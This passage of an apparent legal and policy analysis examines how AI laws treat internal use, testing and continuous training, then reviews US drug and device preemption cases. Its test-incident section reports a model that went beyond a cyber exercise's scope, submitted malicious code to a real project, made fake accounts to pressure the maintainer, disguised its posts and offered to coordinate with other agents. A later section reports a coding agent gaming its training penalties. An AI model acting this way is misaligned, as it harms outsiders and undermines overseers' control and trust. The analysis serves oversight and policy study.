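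Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) made the main case for governing internal use in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written at the research group Apollo Research. They argued that laboratories have a strong reason to keep their best systems for themselves, because a system that speeds up AI research helps to build its successor. Rules that begin at public release would come too late to prevent the two outcomes that worried them. The first was that a misaligned system with wide access inside a company might influence how the company trains later models before anyone noticed. The second was that a system that worked as intended might give one company enormous power while governments and the public could see only its older products.

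SB 53 already deals with some of this, though it doesn't call internal use "deployment". A large developer's published safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model getting around its developer's oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would impose similar duties, with the summaries going to the Commerce Department. It would also require a licensed outside verifier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would have to cover internal use as well as released models, and report at least every six months.

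Three months is a long time at the pace OpenAI describes, so a summary could be out of date when it arrives. OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers before June, but about three times as many by mid-August. The FRONTIER Act is also vague about when internal use begins. Under SB 53, developers review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they decide whether to use it internally at all. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act would require that decision whenever a researcher tries out a half-trained copy.

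A company can set itself a clearer starting point for deployment. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Anthropic thus treated wider internal use as a kind of release, which makes sense because nearly all the severe incidents it recorded with the model involved earlier internal versions rather than the final one.

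If duties apply only to a single model, a company may also just move the work to other models. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments after finding early evidence of dangerous cyber abilities. The computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59.2% in a week, but growth in other models' share offset about 85% of the drop. This is a reason for duties to cover a company's internal use as a whole, as the frameworks do.

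### A test that reached a real software project

The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment also excludes access given mainly for evaluation. This is sensible, since developers should not have to publish a full report before outsiders can check a model for danger, but it assumes that a test affects only the people running it.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave seven models a hacking exercise in which an agent must find protected data on a simulated network. In its *Incident Report*, AISI says it had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK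 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI noticed the activity only because its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

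AISI's settings and some faulty instructions contributed to the agent going outside the permitted scope. In some runs, the prompt misled the agent into treating the exercise as unsolvable within that scope. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise within scope and still went outside it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. After about four additions, the model more often than not called the attack harmful and out of scope when asked separately. With 16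 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in that comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. These were simulations, and some models may have recognised them as such, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The result still matters for lawmakers because a rule requiring testers to tell the model what is off limits would have been easy to follow but not enough. When announcing the investigation, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

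Computer crime laws and ordinary injury suits still apply to a tester who attacks a stranger, even if the test is exempt from the definition of deployment. Suing a foreign government's institute is hard, however. The exemption means only that giving AISI access would not require the developer to publish a report. It made little difference in this case because Anthropic had already launched Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, in June.

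Cases before release are harder to classify as development or deployment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models entered third parties' systems during exercises built by an evaluation partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month.

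Suppose a state required live monitoring of any AI agent under test that can reach the open internet. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks these incidents had a lack of monitoring in common. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he says, "You just don't test without monitoring." Under GAAIA, the state's rule would probably survive for a model already on the market. It might not survive for an unreleased model, because the draft lists deciding whether a model meets safety thresholds before release as an example of development. The outcome might also depend on whether the developer ran or directed the test, since only a developer's acts count as development. The maintainer of an attacked project would suffer the same harm in each case. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave the rule alone, because the rule doesn't concern disclosure, audits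 or incident reports.

The bill's incident reporting has a gap here, though. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- Someone loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

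Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer, not Anthropic, and caused no known harm. The only remaining category is loss of control, which the bill does not define. Anthropic could argue that AISI shut the runs down as soon as it looked, and a regulator could argue that nobody controls an agent that spends days setting up fake accounts unobserved. The 72 hours also start only when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic found the January case in August, having missed it in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts.

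Congress could keep the exemption for evaluation but limit it to access while the tester contains and monitors the model. Reporting could then depend on whether an agent acted against an outsider, whatever the purpose of the run.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

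The cause was in the training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users had seemed to like it in a trial. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

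OpenAI continued to develop GPT-4o after first releasing it in May 2024, and had since made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. It did not think this update was important enough to announce. The FRONTIER Act's test might not have covered the update either, even if GPT-4o had been large enough to be a frontier model. OpenAI offered the new version in the same way as the old one, so it would have had to report it only if retraining had made the model "new".

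### Training on live use

With GPT-4o, OpenAI collected ratings and later used them in training. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, shortened that cycle to a couple of hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) describes how the company trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model was handling over 400 million requests a day.

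Cursor wanted the model to make a suggestion only if the user had at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In the scheme it used to explain the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted, its expected reward is 0.15, so training makes such suggestions more likely. At a 10% chance the expected reward is −0.15, and the model learns not to make them. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

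For a suggestion a in situation x that earns a reward R, the training method changes the weights by

η R ∇ log f_θ(a | x)

where f_θ(a | x) is the probability the model gave that suggestion, ∇ log f_θ(a | x) is the direction in the weights that raises it fastest, and η is the learning rate. This gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the model only if a came from the current weights. Once θ changes, the old responses describe a model that no longer exists. Cursor therefore had to send the new weights to users and collect fresh responses before it could take the next step. Each round took one and a half to two hours.

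Release is a step in this kind of training. A programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion is using a finished product and also scoring an example for the next version. Suppose a state barred companies from training on a person's accepted suggestions without consent. The state would say the rule protects users of a deployed product, and the company would say it restricts training data. If each set of weights is a new model under GAAIA, both are right, because the programmer presses Tab after the morning's model is deployed and before the afternoon's model is. The state would be safer regulating whether companies may record the keystrokes.

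In March 2026 Cursor described doing the same with Composer, its larger coding agent, which it could replace with a new version about every five hours. The training system discarded attempts in which Composer sent a badly formed request to a tool, so the model learned to avoid penalties by sending such requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting the bad requests as failures. Models learn similar tricks when trained in a laboratory, but in this case paying customers encountered them.

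### Memory is different

A product can also seem to learn from its users while its model's weights stay the same. Many chatbots save notes about a person, such as an allergy or a preferred programming language, and add them to later conversations. The notes change the text the model receives, x, but not its weights, θ. Saving or deleting notes therefore doesn't change the probabilities the model computes for any given input text.

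An update to the weights affects every user, and the company usually can't remove one person's contribution without retraining or going back to an older copy. This makes memory much easier to classify than a weight update. A state rule that lets people see and delete their saved notes applies to a deployed product and requires no retraining, whereas a right to have one's influence removed from the weights would regulate training. Memory and weight updates can still interact. OpenAI found in its post-mortem that saved memories sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

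### Treating each release as an event

Defenders of a line based on time have a good answer to much of this. The law can treat every release as a separate event, with duties due on that date, so it doesn't need to decide when development ends for good. The FRONTIER Act's reports work this way, and companies already know when they change a model. For GPT-4o, such a rule would have meant a few reports a year, and a requirement to report any retrained version would have covered the April update.

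The answer works less well for a model updated as often as Composer. A frontier model replaced every five hours would have about 1,750 releases a year, and nobody could write or read that many useful reports. Exempting small changes would let them add up to a large one. If a law counted a rise of two percentage points in harmful answers as substantial, and each update added 0.1 points, no single update would qualify, but the model would reach the two-point limit after 20 updates, or just over four days. A better rule would compare each version with the last one somebody assessed.

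Careful testing takes longer than the five hours between versions of Composer. OpenAI needed about two days to see what was wrong with GPT-4o. A model on Composer's schedule would have gone through nine or ten versions in that time, so an outside assessor would usually be reporting on a version no longer in use. Regulators would do better to assess the training process. They could ask what it rewards, which automatic tests every version must pass before release, and whether the company keeps old versions it can restore. The Food and Drug Administration already lets medical device makers get some planned changes approved in advance.

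That would settle when a company owes a duty, but under GAAIA, which government may impose it would still depend on whether new weights make a new model. If they do, a company that trains on live use is always developing a new model, which would give companies a legal reason never to stop training.

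## How courts divided federal approval from state liability for drugs and devices

For decades, US courts have separated federal review of medical products before sale from state liability afterwards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many drugs and devices before they are sold. People injured by those products sue under state law, often over a design or label the company chose before the sale. The Supreme Court has allowed some of these suits and blocked others. Its rulings differ for devices and prescription drugs, largely because Congress wrote an express preemption clause for devices in 1976 but has never written one for prescription drugs.

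### Clearance and approval of devices

Before 1976, companies could sell new medical devices without federal approval. About 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, and by mid-1975 it had been linked to 16 deaths. California began requiring its own approval of new devices in 1970, and other states also passed device laws. Supreme Court justices recount this history in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008).

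Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which created federal review and cut back the state systems. Under the preemption clause, a state may not keep "any requirement" that relates to a device's safety or effectiveness and is "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements. The FDA can exempt stricter state rules from the clause.

The riskiest devices, such as heart valves and pacemakers, need premarket approval. The company submits its studies, design, manufacturing methods and label, and the FDA decides whether they give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. But Congress let devices already on the market stay there until the FDA reviewed them. To stop their makers from gaining a monopoly, it also let companies sell new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones, a route called 510(k) clearance.

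Lora Lohr's pacemaker had a lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart, that reached the market through the second route. Medtronic told the FDA in October 1982 that the new lead was equivalent to older ones, and the agency agreed the next month. Lohr received her pacemaker in 1987. It failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. She sued in Florida for negligence and for selling a defective product, and Medtronic replied that the 1976 clause barred the suit.

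In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr's Florida-law claims over a failed pacemaker lead proceed. The FDA had cleared the lead through an equivalence notice, which took the agency an average of 20 hours to review, compared with 1,200 for a full approval application. The review compared a new device with an old one that the FDA might never have reviewed, so a dangerous old design could be repeated in a new device. The FDA's letter had told Medtronic that clearance was not approval and that advertising it as approval would be illegal. The agency therefore had not required the lead to have any particular design, so Florida law did not contradict a federal design requirement. The FDA's general rules on manufacturing and labelling did not block the suit either, because they applied to nearly every device.

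*Riegel* concerned a device with full approval. In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The label advised against using it in arteries as calcified as his and gave a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel survived after emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued over the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

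The Court ruled against them 8–1. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that full approval does impose federal requirements on a particular device, because the maker must produce it almost exactly as its application describes. He also held that a state's "requirements" include its common-law duties unless Congress indicates otherwise, so a jury that finds a design negligent is enforcing a state rule about design. Scalia thought juries were less suited to this than regulators, since a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved.

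Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, argued that Congress had meant to stop rival state approval systems, such as California's, not damages suits. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because the clause's wording reached further than Congress had foreseen. Legislators drafting an AI preemption clause have reason to be careful too, because a court may apply the ordinary legal meaning of a word like "requirement" whatever they intended.

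Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act also uses the word "requirement." After *Riegel*, a developer sued for failing to disclose a catastrophic risk could argue that the state's common-law duty to warn is one. The plaintiff would rely on the bill's exemption for generally applicable laws. The Riegels made a similar argument based on an FDA regulation that exempted some general state rules, but the Court said the regulation added only confusion. The plaintiff suing the AI developer would have a better chance because the exemption would be in the statute itself. GAAIA avoids the problem by expressly preserving common-law remedies.

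After *Riegel*, a patient's right to sue over a device's design depended mainly on which route the device had taken to market. Most devices took the easier route. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices as equivalent to ones already on the market and gave full approval to 32. Protecting only companies that went through the longer review makes some sense, but patients have no say in the route and probably don't know which one a device took.

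Neither AI bill would require anything like full approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would publish a report on a frontier model before deploying it, but no federal official would have to find the model safe. Under *Lohr*'s reasoning, such a report gives a court little reason to think the federal government has decided how the model should be designed. GAAIA's preemption does not depend on a federal finding that a model is safe.

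### Suing over a broken federal rule

The device clause bars only state requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them. In *Lohr* the Court held that a state may still award damages when a company breaks a state duty that matches a federal one. Lawyers call this a parallel claim. For example, if the FDA approved a catheter with a certain wall thickness and the factory made the wall thinner, a patient could sue, because state law would require only what federal law already required. The state can also make the patient prove negligence, since that makes its rule narrower than the federal one.

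At the Supreme Court, the Riegels tried to recast their suit as a parallel claim, but they raised the argument too late. The Court confirmed that parallel claims survive full approval but did not decide whether the Riegels had one.

Another case limits how far plaintiffs can rely on federal violations. In the 1980s the FDA twice refused to let a company called AcroMed sell bone screws for spinal surgery. AcroMed and its consultant, the Buckman Company, then split the device into plates and screws, renamed them, and applied to sell them for the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA cleared them in 1986, and surgeons legally used them in spines. Patients later filed about 2,300 suits. Many claimed that the companies had lied to the FDA about the intended use and that the screws would never have reached the market otherwise.

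In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), all nine Supreme Court justices rejected those fraud claims. The Court relied on implied preemption rather than the device clause. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the presumption in favour of state law did not apply because the relationship between an agency and the companies it regulates is federal from start to finish. The FDA can investigate fraud, seek fines, seize products or refer a case for prosecution, and it considers other aims when choosing among these, such as getting useful devices to doctors quickly. If juries in 50 states could punish the same fraud, companies might flood the agency with unwanted documents or not apply at all.

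A federal appeals court said in 2010 that *Riegel* and *Buckman* together leave patients with approved devices a narrow gap for lawsuits. The device clause bars a claim unless the conduct broke federal law, and *Buckman* bars it if that violation is the only basis for suing. The claim must therefore rest on a duty that state law would recognise even if the FDA did not exist.

Appeals courts disagree about whether patients can sue device makers under state law for failing to report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, as federal law requires. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, allowed such a claim in *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013). A man left paralysed after complications with an implanted pain pump argued that Medtronic had broken a state duty to warn by not reporting known problems to the FDA. In *Mink v. Smith & Nephew* (2017), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida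 and two neighbouring states, rejected a similar claim over an artificial hip. It treated reporting as a duty owed to the FDA that only the federal government could enforce, but it let the patient sue over faulty manufacture.

The Ninth Circuit's reading depended on Arizona law, and in 2018 Arizona's supreme court held that the state recognised no such duty. A patient's remedy for an unreported danger can therefore depend on which federal circuit hears the case and on how the state's courts define a warning.

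Reports to a federal agency would raise the same question for AI. If a developer hid a dangerous test result from the Commerce Department, a victim's claim that it had defrauded the department would face a preemption challenge under *Buckman*, but a claim that it had failed to warn its customers would be less vulnerable to one. Unlike device law, the FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general enforce some federal duties, which weakens any argument that Congress wanted only federal officials to police the filings. That does not mean a private person could sue over them.

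### Brand-name drugs and the power to change a label

The FDA had required safety review of new drugs since 1938, long before it reviewed devices. Ginsburg pointed out in *Riegel* that drug review is at least as rigorous as full device approval, yet patients had always been able to sue drug makers. Because the drug statute had no express preemption clause, drug makers had to argue implied preemption.

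Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic in 2000 with nausea from a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, by a method called IV push. The drug reached an artery, gangrene followed, and surgeons amputated her hand and then her forearm. The label warned of the danger but did not tell clinicians to avoid IV push. A jury awarded her $7.4 million. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued to the Supreme Court that it could not lawfully have used the stronger warning the jury wanted, because the FDA had approved the label in 1955 and later changes to it.

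The Court disagreed, 6–3. It explained that drug makers usually need approval before changing a label, but one regulation lets them start using a new or stronger warning while they seek approval. The first report of gangrene and amputation from Wyeth's drug dated from 1967. According to an article by the law firm Dechert (2020), the majority reasoned that Wyeth could have studied the cases as they accumulated and strengthened its warning.

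The FDA could still have rejected the change afterwards. The majority therefore left a defence for companies with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the warning, but Wyeth had none.

In *Levine*, federal approval set a minimum, and the company remained responsible for its label as long as it sold the drug. This fits a product whose dangers emerge in use. Amputations had occurred over three decades, and the court would have had to ignore them if it had treated approval as the end of the company's responsibility.

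### Why the generic maker escaped

Doctors prescribed Reglan, a brand-name drug for stomach problems, to Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy. Their pharmacists gave them generic metoclopramide instead, as state substitution laws allowed. After taking it for several years, both women developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe disorder that causes involuntary movements. They claimed that the generic makers had known the risk of long-term use was much higher than the label indicated.

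In *Pliva v. Mensing* (2011), the Court ruled 5–4 for the generic makers, although *Levine* might seem to decide the case. Federal law required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label. The regulation that would have let Wyeth strengthen its warning in *Levine* let a generic maker change its label only to match a change in the brand's. A generic maker could at most ask the FDA for help in getting the brand-name label changed, and Justice Clarence Thomas held that this was not enough. Under his test, which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson recalls in her dissent in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), state law gives way if the company cannot satisfy it without the government's "special permission and assistance".

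| What federal law let the company do | Brand-name maker | Generic maker |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change | Yes | Only to match the brand-name label |
| Ask the FDA for a stronger warning | Yes | Yes, but the power to ask does not defeat preemption |
| Change the active ingredient or its dose after approval | Only with the FDA's prior approval | No, because the drug must match the brand |
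| Stop selling the drug | Yes | Yes, but the power to stop does not defeat preemption |
| Usual result of a suit over a weak warning | The suit proceeds | Federal law bars it |

If the pharmacists had dispensed brand-name Reglan, the women could have sued its maker under *Levine*. Thomas conceded that to the women the difference "makes little sense", but said Congress would have to change it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that generics already made up about three-quarters of prescriptions. Most courts also refuse to make the brand-name company pay for injuries from another company's copy. A patient who took a generic might therefore have no one to sue over the label, even if the warning was plainly inadequate.

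In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court extended the protection from claims about labels to claims about design. Karen Bartlett took generic sulindac for shoulder pain and developed a reaction that destroyed the skin on about 60% of her body and left her nearly blind. A New Hampshire jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her more than $21 million. Under *Mensing*, Mutual could not strengthen the label, and it could not change the molecule because a generic must have the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug.

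The appeals court had held that Mutual could obey both federal and state law by not selling sulindac. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that a company can always avoid a conflict by leaving the market, so if that option counted, impossibility preemption would almost never apply. In a footnote, he left open whether a state claim could survive if it matched the federal ban on selling a drug that new scientific evidence shows to be dangerous even when used as its label directs.

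The FDA tried to close the gap in 2013 by proposing to let generic makers strengthen warnings on their own. Manufacturers objected that versions of the same drug might then carry different warnings. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2018, leaving in place the labelling rule the Court relied on in *Mensing*.

### What counts as proof that the FDA would have refused

Under *Levine*, brand-name makers could still defend themselves by showing that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) tested that defence. More than 500 people had broken their thigh bones in an unusual way after taking Fosamax, a Merck drug for osteoporosis. In 2008 Merck asked the FDA to let it mention fractures in two parts of the label. The agency agreed to list them among reported side effects, but rejected Merck's proposed text for the warnings section, which described "stress fractures".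 In late 2010, after a task force studied the evidence, the FDA told makers of such drugs to add a warning about unusual thigh fractures. Merck argued that the 2008 rejection showed the FDA would have refused the warning the patients wanted. The patients replied that the agency had objected only to how Merck described the injury.

The Supreme Court left the dispute over the letter unresolved, holding that a judge, not a jury, must decide it and defining the proof required. The company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the company, in an action with legal force, that it would not approve that warning. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result, thought the FDA's failure to act might show that it saw no need for a warning, because since 2007 it has had a duty to act when it learns of new risks that belong on a label.

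After the case returned to the lower courts, a federal judge in New Jersey again ruled for Merck in 2022, finding that the FDA had rejected the warning. The Third Circuit reversed that decision in September 2024, sixteen years after Merck's application. It thought the FDA's letter could be read as an objection to Merck's wording, and held that an ambiguous letter was not enough to displace state law.

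A similar dispute could arise over AI if a federal office reviewed developers' safety plans and a developer later cited the office's comments as a reason for not doing more. *Albrecht* suggests that the office would need to say clearly what it was refusing and why. An informal exchange in which an official raised no objection would give the developer little protection.

### Whether a duty to design a safer drug survives approval

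*Levine* and *Albrecht* concern warnings, which a brand-name maker can strengthen while the drug is on sale. The maker cannot change the active ingredient or the dose without the FDA's prior approval, but before applying for approval it can choose what to develop. Courts disagree about whether a patient can sue over that earlier choice. This dispute is the closest drug law comes to the question of whether state liability may extend to development.

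The plaintiff in *Yates v. Ortho-McNeil-Janssen* (2015) had a stroke at 17 while using Ortho Evra, a brand-name contraceptive patch. She argued that the company should have designed a patch that released less oestrogen. The Sixth Circuit first held that the company could not have lowered the dose after approval. FDA regulations treat such a change as major and require the agency's permission for it, so *Mensing* and *Bartlett* barred that version of the claim.

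She also argued that the company should have chosen a lower dose before it ever applied. The court gave two reasons for rejecting this:

- **Too much guesswork.** A jury would have to suppose that the FDA would have approved the other patch, that she would have used it, and that it would not have caused her stroke.
- **No sale without approval.** Even a company that designed the safer patch could not have sold it without the FDA's permission. In the court's view, she was really saying that the company should never have started selling the approved patch, which was no better than telling Mutual to stop selling sulindac.

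Several trial judges have rejected this reasoning. In *Guidry v. Janssen* (2016), a federal judge in Louisiana let a patient pursue a claim about the original design of the diabetes drug Invokana. In *Holley v. Gilead Sciences* (2019), a federal judge in California did the same for patients who said an HIV drug had damaged their kidneys and bones. In 2014, before *Yates*, a judge in Wisconsin had reached a similar result in a case about a painkiller patch. On this view, impossibility preemption requires a federal law that forbids what state law requires, and no federal law forbids a company from developing a safer drug before it applies for approval. Other trial judges have sided with the Sixth Circuit, including one in New York in a case about the blood thinner Eliquis.

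The critics have the better argument about impossibility. Every new drug needs FDA approval, so if that requirement alone created a conflict, federal law would bar almost every claim about a new drug's design. Drug makers would in effect have the protection that Congress wrote for devices but not for drugs. *Mensing* and *Bartlett* don't require this result, because a generic maker has to copy an existing drug, while the maker of a new drug had a lawful chance to choose a different design.

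The Sixth Circuit's worry about guesswork is still fair, but it concerns causation. A patient who cannot show that a safer version was feasible and would have prevented the injury should lose for that reason, and the court need not rely on federal law. The evidence will vary from case to case. The patients in *Holley* could point to a related compound that Gilead had developed and the FDA approved in 2015, whereas the plaintiff in *Yates* relied on a hypothetical patch.

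The dispute matters for AI because someone harmed by a chatbot may likewise blame a choice made in training, months before release. Neither federal bill would require approval before a model goes on sale, so a developer could not use the second argument in *Yates*. That would change if Congress adopted a licensing system without specifying its effect on injury suits. A developer could then argue that a state-law duty to train the model differently would require it to sell a model the government had not licensed, or sell nothing.

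### Whether *Monsanto v. Durnell* changes the rules

The most recent of these decisions concerned the weedkiller Roundup. John Durnell used it for about 20 years and developed a blood cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that the main ingredient was not likely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a warning. The pesticide law's preemption clause is nearly identical to the device clause, and the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that *Riegel* decided the case. The EPA's approval of a pesticide label creates federal requirements, just as the FDA's approval of a device does, and the company must use that label until the agency approves or requires a change.

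Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought it important that the pesticide law, unlike the device law, provides that registration is no defence to a charge of selling a mislabelled product. As an example, she cited an earlier Roundup product whose label the EPA approved in 1999. The agency later fined Monsanto because that label did not warn that the container could leak onto the user. In her view, a label that the EPA could still find unlawful should not protect the company from a matching state claim.

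For devices, *Durnell* confirms *Riegel* and may make parallel claims harder to win. Durnell argued that Missouri's duty to give adequate warnings matched the federal ban on inadequate ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh answered that this compared the two laws at "far too high a level of generality", and he focused instead on the particular label that the EPA had approved. A device maker will now make the same argument against a patient who relies on a general federal ban on misleading labels. A patient who can show that the company departed from the approved design or label should be unaffected.

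The decision changes very little for prescription drugs. The majority did not reach Monsanto's separate impossibility argument, so *Levine*, *Mensing*, *Bartlett* and *Albrecht* are unchanged. The question in Alito's footnote remains open, although Jackson would have used it to let Durnell's claim survive.

Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning extends. Dechert thinks it applies to non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, whose statutes have similar clauses. Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State-Law Failure-to-Warn Claims* concludes that *Durnell* has replaced *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* as the main precedent on pesticide labels, though the Court did not overrule *Bates*, a 2005 decision more favourable to plaintiffs. The law firm Wiley takes a narrower view in *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), treating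 the decision mainly as an application of the pesticide law's own clause. The narrower view is the safer reading for injury suits over non-prescription drugs and cosmetics, because Congress expressly preserved state product liability law for both.

The majority also noted that a state could still ban Roundup outright. The pesticide law lets states regulate sale and use but not labels, so Missouri could ban a product whose label it could not change. California was in a weaker position in *National Meat* because the federal act in that case gave states no similar power over sales.

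### Who could have prevented the injury

In most of these cases, more than one party could have prevented the injury. Levine's clinician gave her more of the drug than the label recommended and kept injecting after she complained of pain, while Wyeth could have told clinicians not to use IV push. State law can deal with shared blame. After Levine settled with the clinic, she sued Wyeth, and the jury decided that the clinician's mistakes did not excuse the company. Preemption is cruder, because it removes one party from the case before a jury can compare what each party did.

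The party freed from liability is sometimes the one that could have done most to prevent the harm. Medtronic designed both Lohr's pacemaker lead and Riegel's catheter, and it knew more about both products than any patient or doctor could. It had to defend the lead's design in court but not the catheter's, because the FDA had spent longer reviewing the catheter. The extra review may well have made the catheter safer, but it did nothing to compensate a patient if the FDA had missed a defect, and the 1976 law gave patients no federal claim for damages.

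Federal rules let the brand-name company strengthen a drug's warning label, but not the generic company that had sold the pills that caused the injury. The generic company could have reported the danger to the FDA or stopped selling the drug, but the Supreme Court did not accept either option as a reason to let the suit against it proceed. Once generic companies knew they would not have to pay damages for inadequate warnings, they had less reason to look for them.

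A company that rents an AI model cannot yet use the defence that succeeded for generic drug makers in *Mensing*, because only its contract stops it from changing the model. But Congress or an agency might certify particular models and forbid companies that build on them from changing the weights, the filters or the standing instructions. Those companies could then use the defence. If the same law also protected the developer because its model was certified, a person injured by the product might have nobody to sue.

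## What courts did when medical products were modified, combined, copied or restricted in use

Most companies that build on an AI model are free to fine-tune it, connect it to other software or copy it, and a state can then limit how people use the result. Doctors and drug companies do similar things with medical products, and judges have had to decide how federal law applies to the resulting products.

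### Stem cells and what to compare them with

Two groups of doctors sold treatments made from patients' own stem cells. They said they were practising medicine, which states regulate, but the FDA said they were making unapproved drugs. The AI counterpart is a company that downloads a model, fine-tunes it and says it is only using an existing product.

In the first case, a Colorado clinic isolated stem cells from a patient's bone marrow or joint fluid and grew them in a solution, sometimes adding substances that affected what kind of cell they became. It then mixed the cells with an antibiotic and injected them into the damaged tissue. In *United States v. Regenerative Sciences, LLC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order against the clinic. Federal law defines a drug as any article intended to treat disease or affect the body, and the mixture fit that definition even though most of it came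 from the patient. Colorado's definition of medical practice did not change this. The FDA objected to the mixture, not to how doctors injected it, and if state definitions controlled, any state could exempt its doctors from federal drug law.

The clinic also claimed an exemption for "minimally manipulated" cells, meaning cells whose processing has not altered their relevant biological characteristics. Experts disagreed about whether growing the cells changed the genes they expressed. The court did not need to settle that dispute, because the clinic had admitted that the process determined the cells' characteristics, and whoever claims an exemption must prove that it applies.

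The second case was harder because the doctors could argue that they had not altered the cells. Their California clinics removed fat by liposuction, broke down its structure with enzymes, and spun, washed and filtered what remained into a concentrated mixture of cells and debris. They advertised it for dozens of conditions, from arthritis to Alzheimer's, typically at $8,900 a treatment. For patients who had the liposuction and received the mixture on the same day, the doctors relied on an FDA rule that exempts businesses that remove tissue and put "such" tissue back into the same person during one operation.

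Both sides agreed that the material put back had to be the same as the material taken out, but they disagreed about what that material was. If it was fat, the doctors had put back something else. If it was the stem cells and other cells inside the fat, they had put back what they removed, and the trial judge had found that the process did not alter those cells biologically.

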